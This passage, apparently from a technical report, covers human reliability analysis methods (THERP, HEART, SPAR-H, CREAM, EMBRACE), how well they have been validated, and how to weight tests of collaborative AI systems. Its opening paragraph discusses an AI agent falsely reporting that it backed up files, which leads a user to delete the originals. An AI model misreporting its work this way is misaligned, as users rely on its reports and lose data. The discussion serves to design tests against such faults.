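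A tester can turn a delegation failure into a human deviation by working out how a reasonable user would respond to it. If an agent wrongly reports that it has backed up the files, the user may delete the originals. Under a task model that requires a real backup, the deletion would count as a user error, even though the user acted correctly on the information they had. The test should therefore inject the false report as well as the deletion, because the deletion alone would look like carelessness and hide the fault that caused it.

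The simulated user also shouldn't notice every false report. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than people who merely thought it plausible did. These ratings are opinions, so they can't supply a detection rate, but they do support testing severe failures with users who miss them.

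Agents can provoke errors without reporting anything false. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial products for tasks such as planning a holiday. Most participants completed the deliberately simple tasks, but the agents' abilities often didn't match what people expected, and the volume of communication was overwhelming. Both problems would make useful tests. In one, the agent could bury an important question in a long progress report while the simulated user responds only to the last line. A taxonomy might call the missing answer an omission, but shortening the report would probably help more than reminding the user.

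### The objection to "human error"

Some safety researchers object to classifying human errors at all. Bolton cites Richard Cook, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel for the view that erroneous behaviour is a result of problems in a system rather than their cause. On this view, people call an action an error after they know the outcome, though it might have seemed sensible at the time. The label also hides good adaptation, because people keep imperfect systems running by departing from procedures, and nobody investigates the departures that work.

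Stanton and Baber give the example of pilots in the 1940s who kept retracting the landing gear after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that the two switches were identical and side by side, and concluded that "pilot error" was really "designer error". Classifying the error as a slip would have been accurate, but nobody could have learned from that label that the switches needed changing.

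Bolton replies that a taxonomy can describe how behaviour departs from a task model without assigning fault, and can help engineers find the conditions that led to the departure. The critics' own work gives this reply some support. Hollnagel and Dekker object to error as an explanation, but Hollnagel produced the list of phenotypes and Dekker co-authored the comparison of prediction methods by Stanton and colleagues, so both have found classification or prediction useful.

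For testing collaborative AI, the reply largely answers the complaint about blame, because the tester judges the AI system, not the person. If a robot hits someone who reached in early, the robot fails the test, whether or not the person made an error. The tester also fixes the reference before the run, which reduces the problem of hindsight because nobody has to decide after an accident what the person should have done.

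The reply is much weaker on adaptation. The reference is still someone's idea of how people should behave, and developers may train the AI system to steer people back to it. In HelpMeOut, stirring with a fork is always an error, so a monitor trained on those labels would flag someone who used a fork because every spoon was dirty. Using the neutral word "deviation" doesn't help that person if the monitor still interrupts them.

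Collections of failures have a similar bias. Wang, Zhu and colleagues excluded 52 candidate incidents because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. This makes sense for a study of failures, but it probably leaves out cases where a user notices a dangerous action and improvises a way to stop it. Tests drawn from such data would include far more ways for people to make things worse than ways for them to help.

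Testers could correct for this by starting with a broken procedure. They could remove all the clean spoons, give an outdated instruction or make the usual tool fail, then record how experienced people get the job done. Those recordings would supply deviations that the AI system has to support, and testers would judge it on the result and on safety. For example, the robot would pass if it brought the milk even though someone had stirred the coffee with a fork.

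## Where do human error probabilities come from, and how accurate are they?

Human error probabilities come from plant records, simulator runs, laboratory experiments and expert judgement, usually in some combination. They are rough estimates. When teams of specialists predicted how often nuclear operators would fail at the same actions, their predictions often differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, and many were too low for the hardest actions.

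### Counting errors and opportunities

An error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and records seldom contain both. If the owner of the kitchen robot remembers three cups of coffee they forgot to stir last year, but not how many cups they made, the probability could be 0.015 (for 200 cups) or 0.005 (for 600). The count of three may also be too low, because people forget the cups they stirred late after noticing the powder.

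To support one of its methods, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected data from nuclear plants and simulators, records from other industries, published experiments and expert judgement. Each kind of source has its own weakness.

| Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and accident records | Errors people made in real work | Few records of opportunities or of errors that somebody corrected |
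| Simulator runs | A full count of errors and opportunities | Too few runs to measure rare errors |
| Laboratory experiments | Many trials under controlled conditions | Simple tasks, often far from the real job |
| Expert judgement | A figure for any error, however rare | Bias, and no count behind the figure |

Rare errors are hard to measure even when every error is counted. If the true probability of failure is 1 in 100, all of 14 crews will succeed about 87% of the time, and if it is 1 in 100,000, they will almost always succeed. Bye (2018) points out in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* that 14 successes in 14 runs therefore aren't enough to tell which probability is right. Bye's laboratory at Halden in Norway carried out more than 250 simulator runs between 2002 and 2018. Even if every run had tested the same action and none had failed, the failure probability could still have been as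 high as 1.2%.

Analysts fill such gaps with judgement. In one method, experts state a probability. In another, they say which of two errors is more likely, and the analyst uses a few errors with known probabilities to convert many such comparisons into probabilities. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, warn that both methods need tight controls against bias. They found 72 tools and acronyms related to human reliability and judged 17 of the methods potentially useful to Britain's safety regulator. Three of these, THERP, HEART and SPAR-H, show the main ways of turning scattered data into a probability for a particular task.

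### THERP adds up the steps

Alan Swain developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and he and Henry Guttmann published its handbook in 1983. The analyst divides a task into small steps, looks up an error probability for each step in the handbook's tables, and adjusts it for performance shaping factors such as stress. The analyst then draws a tree of the ways the task can succeed or fail, and adds the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure to get the task's overall probability of failure.

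Suppose each of the six coffee steps has an error probability of 0.01, the errors are independent, and any one error spoils the drink. The exact probability of a spoiled drink is 1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.0585. Adding the six probabilities gives 0.06, which is a close approximation. Adding is less accurate when the probabilities are larger. If each step has an error probability of 0.1, the sum is 0.60 but the exact probability is 0.47.

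THERP also accounts for recovery from errors. If the robot's reminders prompt the person to stir the drink four out of five times that they forget, the probability of an unstirred drink falls from 0.01 to 0.002.

Errors are often not independent, however. THERP has five levels of dependence, which determine how likely a second error is once the first has happened. In the formulas below, N is the probability of the second error on its own.

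| Dependence | Probability of the second error after the first | If N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |

This matters for the drug pump described earlier, where a nurse could skip a setting and then skip it again in the review. If each omission has a probability of 0.01 and they are independent, the nurse makes both once in 10,000 treatments. With high dependence, the nurse makes both about once in 200. The analyst's judgement of the level of dependence can therefore change the estimate fiftyfold. That judgement is based on factors such as whether the same person does both steps and how close together the steps are.

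Assessors need one or two weeks of training to use THERP, and a full analysis takes a lot of work. Swain later wrote a shorter version called ASEP (Accident Sequence Evaluation Program).

### HEART multiplies by error-producing conditions

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams introduced in 1985, treats the task as a whole. The analyst picks the closest of nine generic tasks, each with its own error probability. They then choose from 38 error-producing conditions, such as inexperience or shortage of time. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it can increase the probability. The analyst also judges what proportion of that maximum effect applies. The formula is

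HEP = generic value × product of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

HEART's generic error probability for a routine, highly practised and rapid task is 0.02, and its multiplier for shortage of time is 11. Both might apply to someone making coffee before catching a train. If the analyst judges that 0.4 of the maximum effect applies, the result is 0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] = 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. Another analyst watching the same person could choose a different proportion and get a different probability.

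| Proportion of the maximum effect | Calculation | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 × 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 × 5 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 × 9 | 0.18 |

The highest answer is 4.5 times the lowest, and HEART provides no scale for deciding which answer is right. The example may also count the same thing twice, since "rapid" is already part of the generic task. Bell and Holroyd list double counting among HEART's weaknesses.

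Disagreements between analysts grow when several conditions apply. In Bell and Holroyd's example, an operator follows a procedure to restore a system to its original state, a task with a generic error probability of 0.003. The operator is inexperienced (multiplier 3, proportion 0.4), has to use a technique opposite to the usual one (multiplier 6, proportion 1.0), and underestimates the risk (multiplier 4, proportion 0.8). The resulting error probability is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4 = 0.11. An analyst who halved all three proportions would get 0.03.

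HEART is quick to use, and its list of conditions suggests what to fix. But it treats the conditions as independent multipliers, can't represent dependence between errors, and can lower a probability for good conditions only through the choice of generic task.

### SPAR-H starts from two values

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H), developed for the NRC, is simpler still. It uses a nominal error probability of 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do). The analyst then rates eight shaping factors: available time, stress, training, complexity, equipment design, procedures, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and a favourable rating can lower the probability, which HEART's conditions cannot do.

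A simple product of multipliers can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. HEART just caps the result at 1. SPAR-H has a correction, in which N is the nominal value and F is the product of the multipliers:

HEP = N × F / [N × (F − 1) + 1]

For a diagnosis with F = 10, the simple product is 0.10 and the corrected value is 0.09, so the correction hardly matters. With F = 200, the simple product is 2 and the corrected value is 0.67.

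SPAR-H's developers calibrated its nominal values against other methods and took its multipliers from a review of those methods, which included THERP and HEART. Agreement between SPAR-H and THERP on a probability is therefore weak evidence that either is correct. The only test of ASEP that Bell and Holroyd found has a similar flaw, because Swain compared ASEP's estimates with THERP's.

### Kirwan's test against known values

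A better test compares estimates with measured probabilities. Barry Kirwan and colleagues published one in 1997, with 30 practitioners and 30 tasks. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a quick screening method. The researchers knew the true error probability for each task, but the practitioners did not.

Bell and Holroyd report that the estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values. All three were reasonably accurate, though practitioners could have applied each more consistently. No method was better than the others, so HEART's simplicity did not make it much less accurate in this test.

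But a correlation shows only that people gave higher estimates to tasks with higher error rates. If every estimate were exactly ten times too low, the correlation would still be perfect. Bell and Holroyd do not give the share of estimates that fell within a factor of ten of the true rate, which would be more useful to someone who needs the probabilities themselves. Tasks with known error rates are also unlikely to be a fair sample, because researchers can measure common errors more easily than rare ones.

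### Fourteen crews in a simulator

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared predictions with the behaviour of licensed operators in the Halden simulator. Fourteen crews each faced an easier and a harder version of two simulated accidents, a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Simulator problems reduced the usable runs for the water-supply accidents to ten. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions without seeing how the crews had done.

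The table shows some of the actions and how many crews failed. "Failure" often meant missing a deadline that the researchers had set, so a crew could fail and still bring the plant under control.

| Action | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Notice a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 7 of 7 |
| Isolate the damaged steam generator, with a broken steam line and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
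| Isolate the damaged steam generator in the easier version | 1 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators dry out, with two of three level readings wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Start the same cooling in the easier version | 0 of 10 |
| Start the cooling before core damage, after missing the earlier deadline | 0 of 7 |

The failure rate depended much more on the conditions than on the type of action. Isolating a steam generator had a failure rate of 7% in one version and 50% in the other, so a table that listed a single probability for it would be badly wrong for at least one version.

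The analysts' predictions for the same action varied widely. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each action, they differed by a factor of about 100 on average for the burst tube and about 10 for the loss of water. No method was consistently high or low. This is a problem for regulators who screen out minor risks using a method that is supposed to be cautious. ASEP, for example, gave estimates that were too low for some of the hardest actions.

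Many teams underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest actions. In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Dang and colleagues trace several of the low estimates to the assumption that a crew has no more thinking to do once it has opened the right procedure. Some methods allow this assumption without saying when it is safe. When the water supply was lost, however, crews became so absorbed in the steps for restoring it that they did not react to the water levels on their displays.

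Many predicted failure probabilities were too high for the crews that missed the first cooling deadline. Most teams applied THERP's dependence rules, which raise the probability of a second failure after a first. But all seven crews started the cooling before the core would have been damaged. The plant had changed in the meantime, and new information helped them recover. A first failure can therefore make a second more or less likely, and an analyst has to consider what the person will learn between the two chances, as well as whether it is the same person.

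Nearly all the predictions for easier actions were consistent with the results, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy, because when none of 14 crews failed, the data were compatible with any probability from about 0.0001 to 0.13. The NRC researchers therefore relied more on whether each team had ranked the actions correctly by difficulty. Taken together, the predictions mostly followed the observed order, but many individual teams ranked the actions incorrectly. Some also gave very similar probabilities to actions of very different difficulty. One team's estimates for the easiest and hardest burst-tube actions differed by only a factor of ten, although every crew failed the hardest and none failed the easiest.

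HEART was among the best methods on the burst tube, with a good ranking and estimates that mostly fitted the data, but it did less well on the loss of water. The team using ATHEANA, which asks analysts to imagine how a situation could lead people into error, made mostly poor estimates for the burst tube. It then saw how the crews had done and adjusted its analysis, and its estimates for the loss of water were very close to the data. One team's improvement is thin evidence, but it suggests that watching a few of the actual people may help more than choosing a better method.

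### Two teams with the same method

Almost every method in the international study had only one team, so the results could not show how much of the spread came from the analysts. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up designed to find out. Two teams used each of four methods, and a ninth team used a hybrid. The teams predicted how operators from an American plant would perform in its training simulator, and unlike the teams in the international study, they could visit the plant and interview its trainers.

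All four crews failed the hardest action, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two actions with data. Most teams ranked the actions correctly, apart from some confusion about the order of the two hardest, but many again underestimated the hardest one.

For most actions, two teams using the same method differed by about a factor of ten or less, which Liao and colleagues regard as better than they might have expected. That is still a large difference in practice. If one analyst estimates that a person will leave 1 cup in 100 unstirred and another estimates 1 in 10, developers would reach different conclusions about whether the robot should remind people to stir. The teams using SPAR-H agreed least, even though its worksheet is meant to make analysts consistent.

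The disagreements came from decisions that the methods leave to the analyst. Analysts divided tasks into steps differently, estimated different times for the same work, and differed on whether to assume that somebody would catch the error. When a method had no factor for a problem they could see, some stretched another factor to cover it. More detailed analysis usually led to a better understanding of the situation, but not always to a better probability estimate.

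The teams' estimates also differed widely for the action they all considered easiest. Liao and colleagues interpret this as a lack of consensus about how often people fail when conditions are good. Four crews were too few to settle that question, because everyone expected them all to succeed.

The spread was somewhat smaller than in the international study for all but the easiest action. The plant visits and the analysts' familiarity with American crews may have helped. Some analysts had also taken part in the earlier study, so the improvement may not carry over to people using these methods for the first time.

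### Thirty years of evidence for HEART

In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked HEART's error-producing conditions against three decades of research. They searched about 25,000 papers and abstracts and found only 180 papers reporting experiments with usable error counts, at least ten people per condition, and participants who resembled the working population.

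They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including time pressure, which has a multiplier of about 11, and revised the other six. They also kept multipliers when they found no new evidence against them, so an unchanged multiplier was not necessarily confirmed. For example, they kept the condition for a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives although nobody had studied it systematically.

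| Condition | Old multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent displays or procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep, per 24 hours of sleep lost | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| More team members than necessary, per extra person | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Age, per ten years from 25 to 85, for recall and detection tasks | 1.02 | 1.16 |

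The evidence for some of these is slim. The only new study on unnecessary team members found that people taking a driving test were 1.29 times as likely to fail with another candidate in the car. The multiplier for age has better support, from about 15 papers. If it compounds with age, an 85-year-old would be about 2.4 times as likely as a 25-year-old to make an error of this kind, whereas the old value implied a difference of 13%.

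Bell and Williams also added two conditions that can raise the probability of error. Time of day can raise it by a factor of 2.4, and people are least reliable at about three in the morning. Distraction or interruption can raise it by up to a factor of four. An AI monitor meant to prevent errors could therefore cause one by interrupting someone with a false alarm, so a tester may need to use a higher error rate for the steps just after an alarm.

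The review covered the multipliers for single conditions. It did not test whether analysts choose the right conditions and proportions, and those choices caused much of the disagreement in the simulator studies.

### What the simulator databases add

Operators already practise in simulators, so each training session could supply counts of both errors and opportunities for error. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes a system that the NRC developed with a nuclear plant in Texas to record these sessions. By March 2018, SACADA held 26,153 records of a crew performing a step. Instructors had rated 209 of these performances (0.8%) unsatisfactory.

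That is far more data than the Halden study had, but it is spread over 2,155 different steps, each performed by only 12 crews on average. An analyst still has to pool steps that seem alike, and the result depends on which ones they pool.

The Korean HuREX database has about 45,000 data points from a simulator of the APR1400, a modern reactor with a computerised control room, according to Kim, one of the researchers who use the database. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) presents joint work by Korean and American researchers on ways to derive error probabilities from the SACADA and HuREX databases. Park, Boring and colleagues used a simplified simulator to collect more data at lower cost. The NRC has since had the Korean data and the simplified-simulator data re-examined to see how automation, self-checking and peer checking affect reliability.

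The most recent figures come from *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). EMBRACE breaks a procedure into very small tasks and gives each an error probability based on HuREX. The table shows some of these probabilities for good conditions.

| Small task | Error probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a simple value | 0.00011 | 1 in 9,000 |
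| Operating a control with fixed positions | 0.00184 | 1 in 540 |
| Diagnosing | 0.00216 | 1 in 460 |
| Moving to another procedure | 0.00562 | 1 in 180 |
| Adjusting a continuous control | 0.0153 | 1 in 65 |

These values are useful because they separate reading from adjusting, whose error probabilities differ by a factor of about 140. But six kinds of reading and checking have exactly the same value, probably because operators made too few errors to reveal any difference.

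EMBRACE multiplies these values by shaping factors, adds them up, and reduces the total to allow for colleagues who catch errors. It then adds the probability that the crew runs out of time:

probability of running out of time = 1 − Φ[ln(time available / time required) / 0.3403]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.3403 describes how much response times varied in the Korean simulator. If a crew has 20 minutes for a job that takes 10, the probability is about 0.02. If the analyst estimates that the job takes 15 minutes instead, it rises to about 0.20. The analyst's estimate of the time required can therefore change the answer tenfold, even though the constant is based on thousands of observations.

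The shaping factors are also debatable. EMBRACE gives crew dynamics a multiplier of 1, which means no effect, whereas the Halden researchers considered teamwork an important reason some crews did better than others. The Korean crews may have differed less from one another, or the database may not capture teamwork well.

In EMBRACE, Kim and colleagues assume that the true value of an error probability below 0.001 could be ten times higher or lower than the middle estimate, so an estimate of 0.0005 has a range of 0.00005 to 0.005. Their 2026 study tested whether analysts could use the method's software easily, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities predict what a new group of operators will do. In *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, Levine (2025) still names the lack of validated models and data as a main obstacle to accuracy.

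## How should error probabilities weight the test results?

Even rough error probabilities make test results more meaningful, because an unweighted failure rate depends on how many tests of each kind the developers happened to write. The probabilities are too uncertain to forecast failures precisely, but they can show which deviations deserve attention first and which conclusions depend on a guess.

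Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on pictures taken there at random would be 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting their cat and dog results four to three.

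### The weighted sum

For partner deviations, the tester multiplies three numbers for each deviation and adds up the products:

expected harm per task = sum of (probability of the deviation × chance that the AI system fails to tolerate it × severity of the failure)

The tests measure only the chance of failure. The error probability has to come from recordings or human reliability analysis, and the severity is a judgement.

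Suppose the developers of the kitchen robot test three deviations and treat every failure as equally severe.

| Deviation | Probability per task | Tests failed | Expected failures per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to stir | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| Pouring before the water has boiled | 0.001 | 40% | 0.0004 |
| Reaching across the robot's arm | 0.0001 | 90% | 0.00009 |
| Total | | | 0.00099 |

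The plain average of the three failure rates is 45%, but the robot would fail only about once in 1,000 tasks. The average is also easy to change by choosing a different mix of tests. If 80 of 100 tests involve forgotten stirring and 10 involve each of the other two errors, the robot fails 17% of them. If 80 involve reaching across the arm instead, it fails 76.5%.

The weighted total depends heavily on the probabilities. If people pour too early in 1 task in 100, ten times as often as the table assumes, the total rises to 0.00459 and early pouring accounts for 87% of it. Analysts in the simulator studies often disagreed by that much. Running more tests would not reveal this error. With 100 tests of early pouring, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is already about 30% to 50%, a much smaller uncertainty than a factor of ten.

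Severity can also reverse the priorities. If a blow from the arm counts as 100 times as bad as a spoiled drink, reaching across the arm contributes 0.009 of the total 0.0099.

The sum should also include tasks in which the person behaves correctly. The person makes none of the three deviations in about 98.9% of tasks. If the robot fails in only 1 in 1,000 of those tasks, perhaps by withholding the milk, they add as many failures as the three deviations combined.

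### Finding faults or estimating reliability

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Testers looking for faults want hard and unusual cases and don't need weights. Estimating reliability requires an operational profile, which describes what users ask of the system and how often.

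Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A test suite built from an error taxonomy may therefore find many faults but miss the ones that matter most to users.

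Testers could get the right weights automatically by sampling tasks as they occur in real use. For a billing assistant, Zhao suggests a hypothetical requirement of 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. If the conversations are independent, 119 without a serious failure would meet this requirement. But a deviation that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would probably not appear in that sample. It is more efficient to test rare deviations much more often than they occur and then reduce their weight, a technique called importance sampling.

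The failure rate for each deviation is an average over the different ways people make the same error. For example, one person who forgets to stir puts the kettle back at once, while another stands holding the spoon. Such details can greatly affect how an AI system responds. In one experiment that Zhao cites, changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Testers should therefore run each deviation in several forms, in roughly the proportions that real users produce.

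### Probabilities from CREAM

The error generator that Bolton, Molinaro and Houser built in 2019 could show that an error might cause a failure, however unlikely the error was. In *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021) attached probabilities to the errors in the same task-based taxonomy. They took the probabilities from Hollnagel's 1998 Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM).

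An analyst using CREAM rates nine conditions: the organisation, the working environment, the human-machine interface, procedures, the number of simultaneous goals, available time, time of day, experience and teamwork. In the basic version, the analyst uses these ratings to determine how much control the person has over their work. The error probability is between 0.000005 and 0.01 for "strategic" control and between 0.1 and 1 for "scrambled" control.

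In the extended version, the analyst also decides which of four cognitive functions each step relies on: observation, interpretation, planning or execution. The method lists 13 ways these functions can fail. For each step, the analyst chooses the most likely failure of the relevant function and adjusts its standard probability for the conditions.

Bolton and colleagues used a later, simplified formula. Each condition scores 1 if it improves performance, −1 if it reduces it and 0 if it has no effect, and S is the total:

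error probability = 10^(C + aS² + bS + c)

C is the logarithm of a typical error probability for the cognitive function, and a, b and c adjust it for the conditions. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Function | C | a | b | c | Probability if S = 0 | Probability if S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | −2.0775 | 0.0055 | −0.2458 | 0.2840 | 0.016 | 0.0020 |
| Interpretation | −1.3495 | 0.0041 | −0.2046 | 0.2244 | 0.075 | 0.013 |
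| Planning | −2.0000 | 0.0052 | −0.2828 | 0.4019 | 0.025 | 0.0023 |
| Execution | −2.4120 | 0.0065 | −0.2860 | 0.4079 | 0.0099 | 0.0009 |

Oddly, rating every condition as neutral gives a higher probability for planning than leaving the conditions unrated. The program uses 10^C, which is 0.01 for planning, if the analyst rates no conditions, but the probability is 0.025 if the analyst rates them all as neutral.

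The program links each error in the taxonomy to a cognitive function. For example, remembering one spoonful instead of two is an observation error, stopping while powder is still visible can be an interpretation error, and pressing the wrong switch is an execution error. When several wrong moves are possible, the model assigns them equal probability. The method therefore estimates how often people go wrong at a step, but it provides little evidence on whether they are more likely to skip the step or repeat it, which a tester needs to know to weight omissions against repetitions.

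### The cash machine

Bolton and colleagues tried the method on two cash machine designs. One gives out the money before returning the card, so people may leave without the card once they have their money. The other returns the card first. They set S at 4 because most people know cash machines well.

Bolton and colleagues first tried a probabilistic model checker, which normally calculates the exact probability of a failure, but it ran out of memory after more than 24 hours on a computer with 128 gigabytes. They switched to statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations of the model and estimates the probability from the results. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues had used this approach with robots for the same reason in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020).

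The check took 37 seconds for 25,000 runs. With the cash-first machine, the simulated customer left the card behind 4.5% of the time, and left either the card or the cash 7.3% of the time (99% confidence interval 6.9% to 7.8%). With the card-first machine, the customer left one or the other 6.4% of the time. Returning the card first made the customer significantly less likely to leave it, but the customer could still forget the cash.

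Bolton and colleagues compare the 4.5% with laboratory studies in which people forgot a final step about 5% of the time when the design encouraged that error. But they acknowledge that the rate for real cash machines is unclear and that their predictions seem high. The match also depends on their choice of S, since moving it by one point changes the probability of a planning error by a factor of about 1.7.

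Running time grew in proportion to the number of runs, which Bolton and colleagues regard as good evidence that the method can handle industrial systems. But rare failures need far more runs. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with the same relative precision would take about 20 million runs, or roughly eight hours at the same speed.

The method assumes that only the person behaves unpredictably, which is a more serious limitation for collaborative AI. A developer could measure how likely the AI system is to give each response and add those probabilities to the model, but would have to measure them in every situation that matters.

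### How much to trust CREAM

Bolton and colleagues say that human factors engineers largely prefer CREAM, and that its successful use in nuclear plants, hospitals and other settings has validated it well. Successful use is much weaker evidence than a comparison with counted errors. Bolton and colleagues also cite *Screening, sensitivity, and uncertainty for the CREAM method of Human Reliability Analysis* (Bedford, Bayley and Revie, 2013), which reports problems including large error ranges and disagreements between CREAM's versions.

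In an earlier draft, *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (2008), Bedford and Bayley worked through all 31,104 possible combinations of ratings. For fewer than 1% of these combinations, all 13 probabilities from CREAM's extended version fell within the range given by its basic version.

The draft also contains the simplified formula, with the same parameters that Bolton and colleagues use. Bedford and Bayley designed it for screening and fitted it to CREAM's weighting factors, not to counts of human errors. Their error bounds, meant to contain 90% of extended CREAM's probabilities, range from a factor of about 7 in either direction for planning to about 24 for observation. The planning probability of 0.0023 for the cash machine could therefore be between 0.0003 and 0.015. This range covers only the possible difference between the formula and extended CREAM, which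 may itself be wrong about real people.

Hollnagel presented CREAM's numbers as plausible rather than definitive. In 2012 he added a note to *CREAM*, his web page on the method, calling the method obsolete, partly because it focuses on how actions fail instead of how performance varies.

A follow-up by Bolton, Riabova and colleagues, *Negative Transfer in Task-based Human Reliability Analysis*, compared the formula's predictions with the results of an experiment. Ten people used four keys to pack fruit on a screen, and then the experimenters swapped what the keys did.

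| | Predicted errors | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar keys | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Swapped keys | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The paper calls both predictions accurate, but the model predicted an increase of about a quarter when the reported average more than tripled. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because the paper states that each of the ten people made between 2 and 15 errors after the swap, which would make the average at least 3.3, higher than the one reported. Bolton and colleagues argued in 2021 that relative accuracy matters more than absolute accuracy, and on this evidence the formula's relative accuracy is poor.

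### Errors come in clusters

A tester might simulate whole tasks by drawing each error independently at its estimated probability. This would produce too few tasks with several errors.

*When minimal assistance is not enough* (Yaddaden, Bier and colleagues, 2026) analysed videos of 40 older adults who shopped and cooked for guests, about half of them with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Twenty-eight made at least one critical error, such as crossing a road without looking, and 19 made more than two. Given that 12 people made none, only about five would be expected to make more than two if errors were independent and everyone had the same error rate. Differences in health explain part of the excess, but even among the 21 people without a diagnosis, four made more than two critical errors, compared with about one predicted by the same calculation.

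*The complexity of the relationship between neuropsychological deficits and impairment in everyday tasks after stroke* shows a similar pattern. Its healthy participants made an average of 0.95 errors per trial, with a variance of 1.4. If errors were independent and occurred at a common rate, the variance would be about equal to the average.

Clustering makes combinations of errors much more common. Suppose one person in ten makes each of two errors with a probability of 0.1, and everyone else makes neither. The average probability of each error is 0.01, so independent sampling would produce both in 1 task in 10,000. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. To reproduce this, a tester can first draw the kind of person and their condition, such as tired or distracted, and then draw errors at that person's rates. HelpMeOut's faulty episodes average only 1.07 injected errors, so we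 can learn little from Wang and colleagues' results about how well monitors handle someone who makes several errors in one episode.

### People correct themselves, and the AI system reacts

People correct many of their errors within moments. In a laboratory task described in *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention*, healthy people corrected 99.4% of their errors and people with Alzheimer's disease corrected 74.8%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they made. A simulator that used the same error rate for both groups and ignored correction would not reproduce the difference in how many errors remained uncorrected.

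People sometimes correct an error before they complete the wrong action. *Errors and Action Monitoring* defines a correction ratio as the number of these partial errors divided by the number of incorrect actions begun. If someone starts towards the wrong jar 40 times and stops themselves 30 times, the ratio is 0.75. A robot might react to all 40, and could collide with the person's hand as it changed direction. Tests therefore need the probability that a person starts an error and the time they take to correct it, as well as the probability that the error goes uncorrected.

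The AI system's response also affects the probability of later human errors. Suppose the robot's reminders prevent 0.008 unstirred drinks per task, but it also interrupts 10% of the tasks in which the person is doing fine. If an interruption raises the chance of omitting the next step from 0.01 to 0.04, the largest effect HEART now allows for distraction, the robot causes about 0.003 new omissions per task. With independent sampling, the test results would include the prevented errors but not the new ones.

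Error rates from assisted people also depend on the help they received. In the study by Yaddaden and colleagues, occupational therapists gave verbal help to 31 of the 40 participants, so the error counts already reflect help from an attentive partner. A simulator should instead choose each action using probabilities that depend on everything that has happened so far, including what the AI system said, but nobody has measured most of those probabilities.

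### Decisions that need less precision

Developers can make some decisions without accurate probabilities. If a new version of the robot fails no more often than the old one on any deviation, and is no worse when the person does everything correctly, it is at least as good overall whatever the weights. This assumes that the new version doesn't change how people behave.

When the results are mixed, developers can calculate how wrong a probability would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the new version fails on 10% of early pours instead of 40%, but on 6% of forgotten stirrings instead of 5%. If people forget to stir in 1 task in 100, the new version is better as long as they pour early in more than about 1 task in 3,000. The estimate was 1 in 1,000, so a tenfold overestimate could reverse the decision, and it would be worth recording some real users before deciding.

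Ranking deviations by order of magnitude is also fairly safe when the gaps are large. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the order of two deviations is certain only if their expected harms differ by a factor of a hundred. No two of the three deviations in the kitchen example differ by that much, so the developers should treat them as roughly tied.

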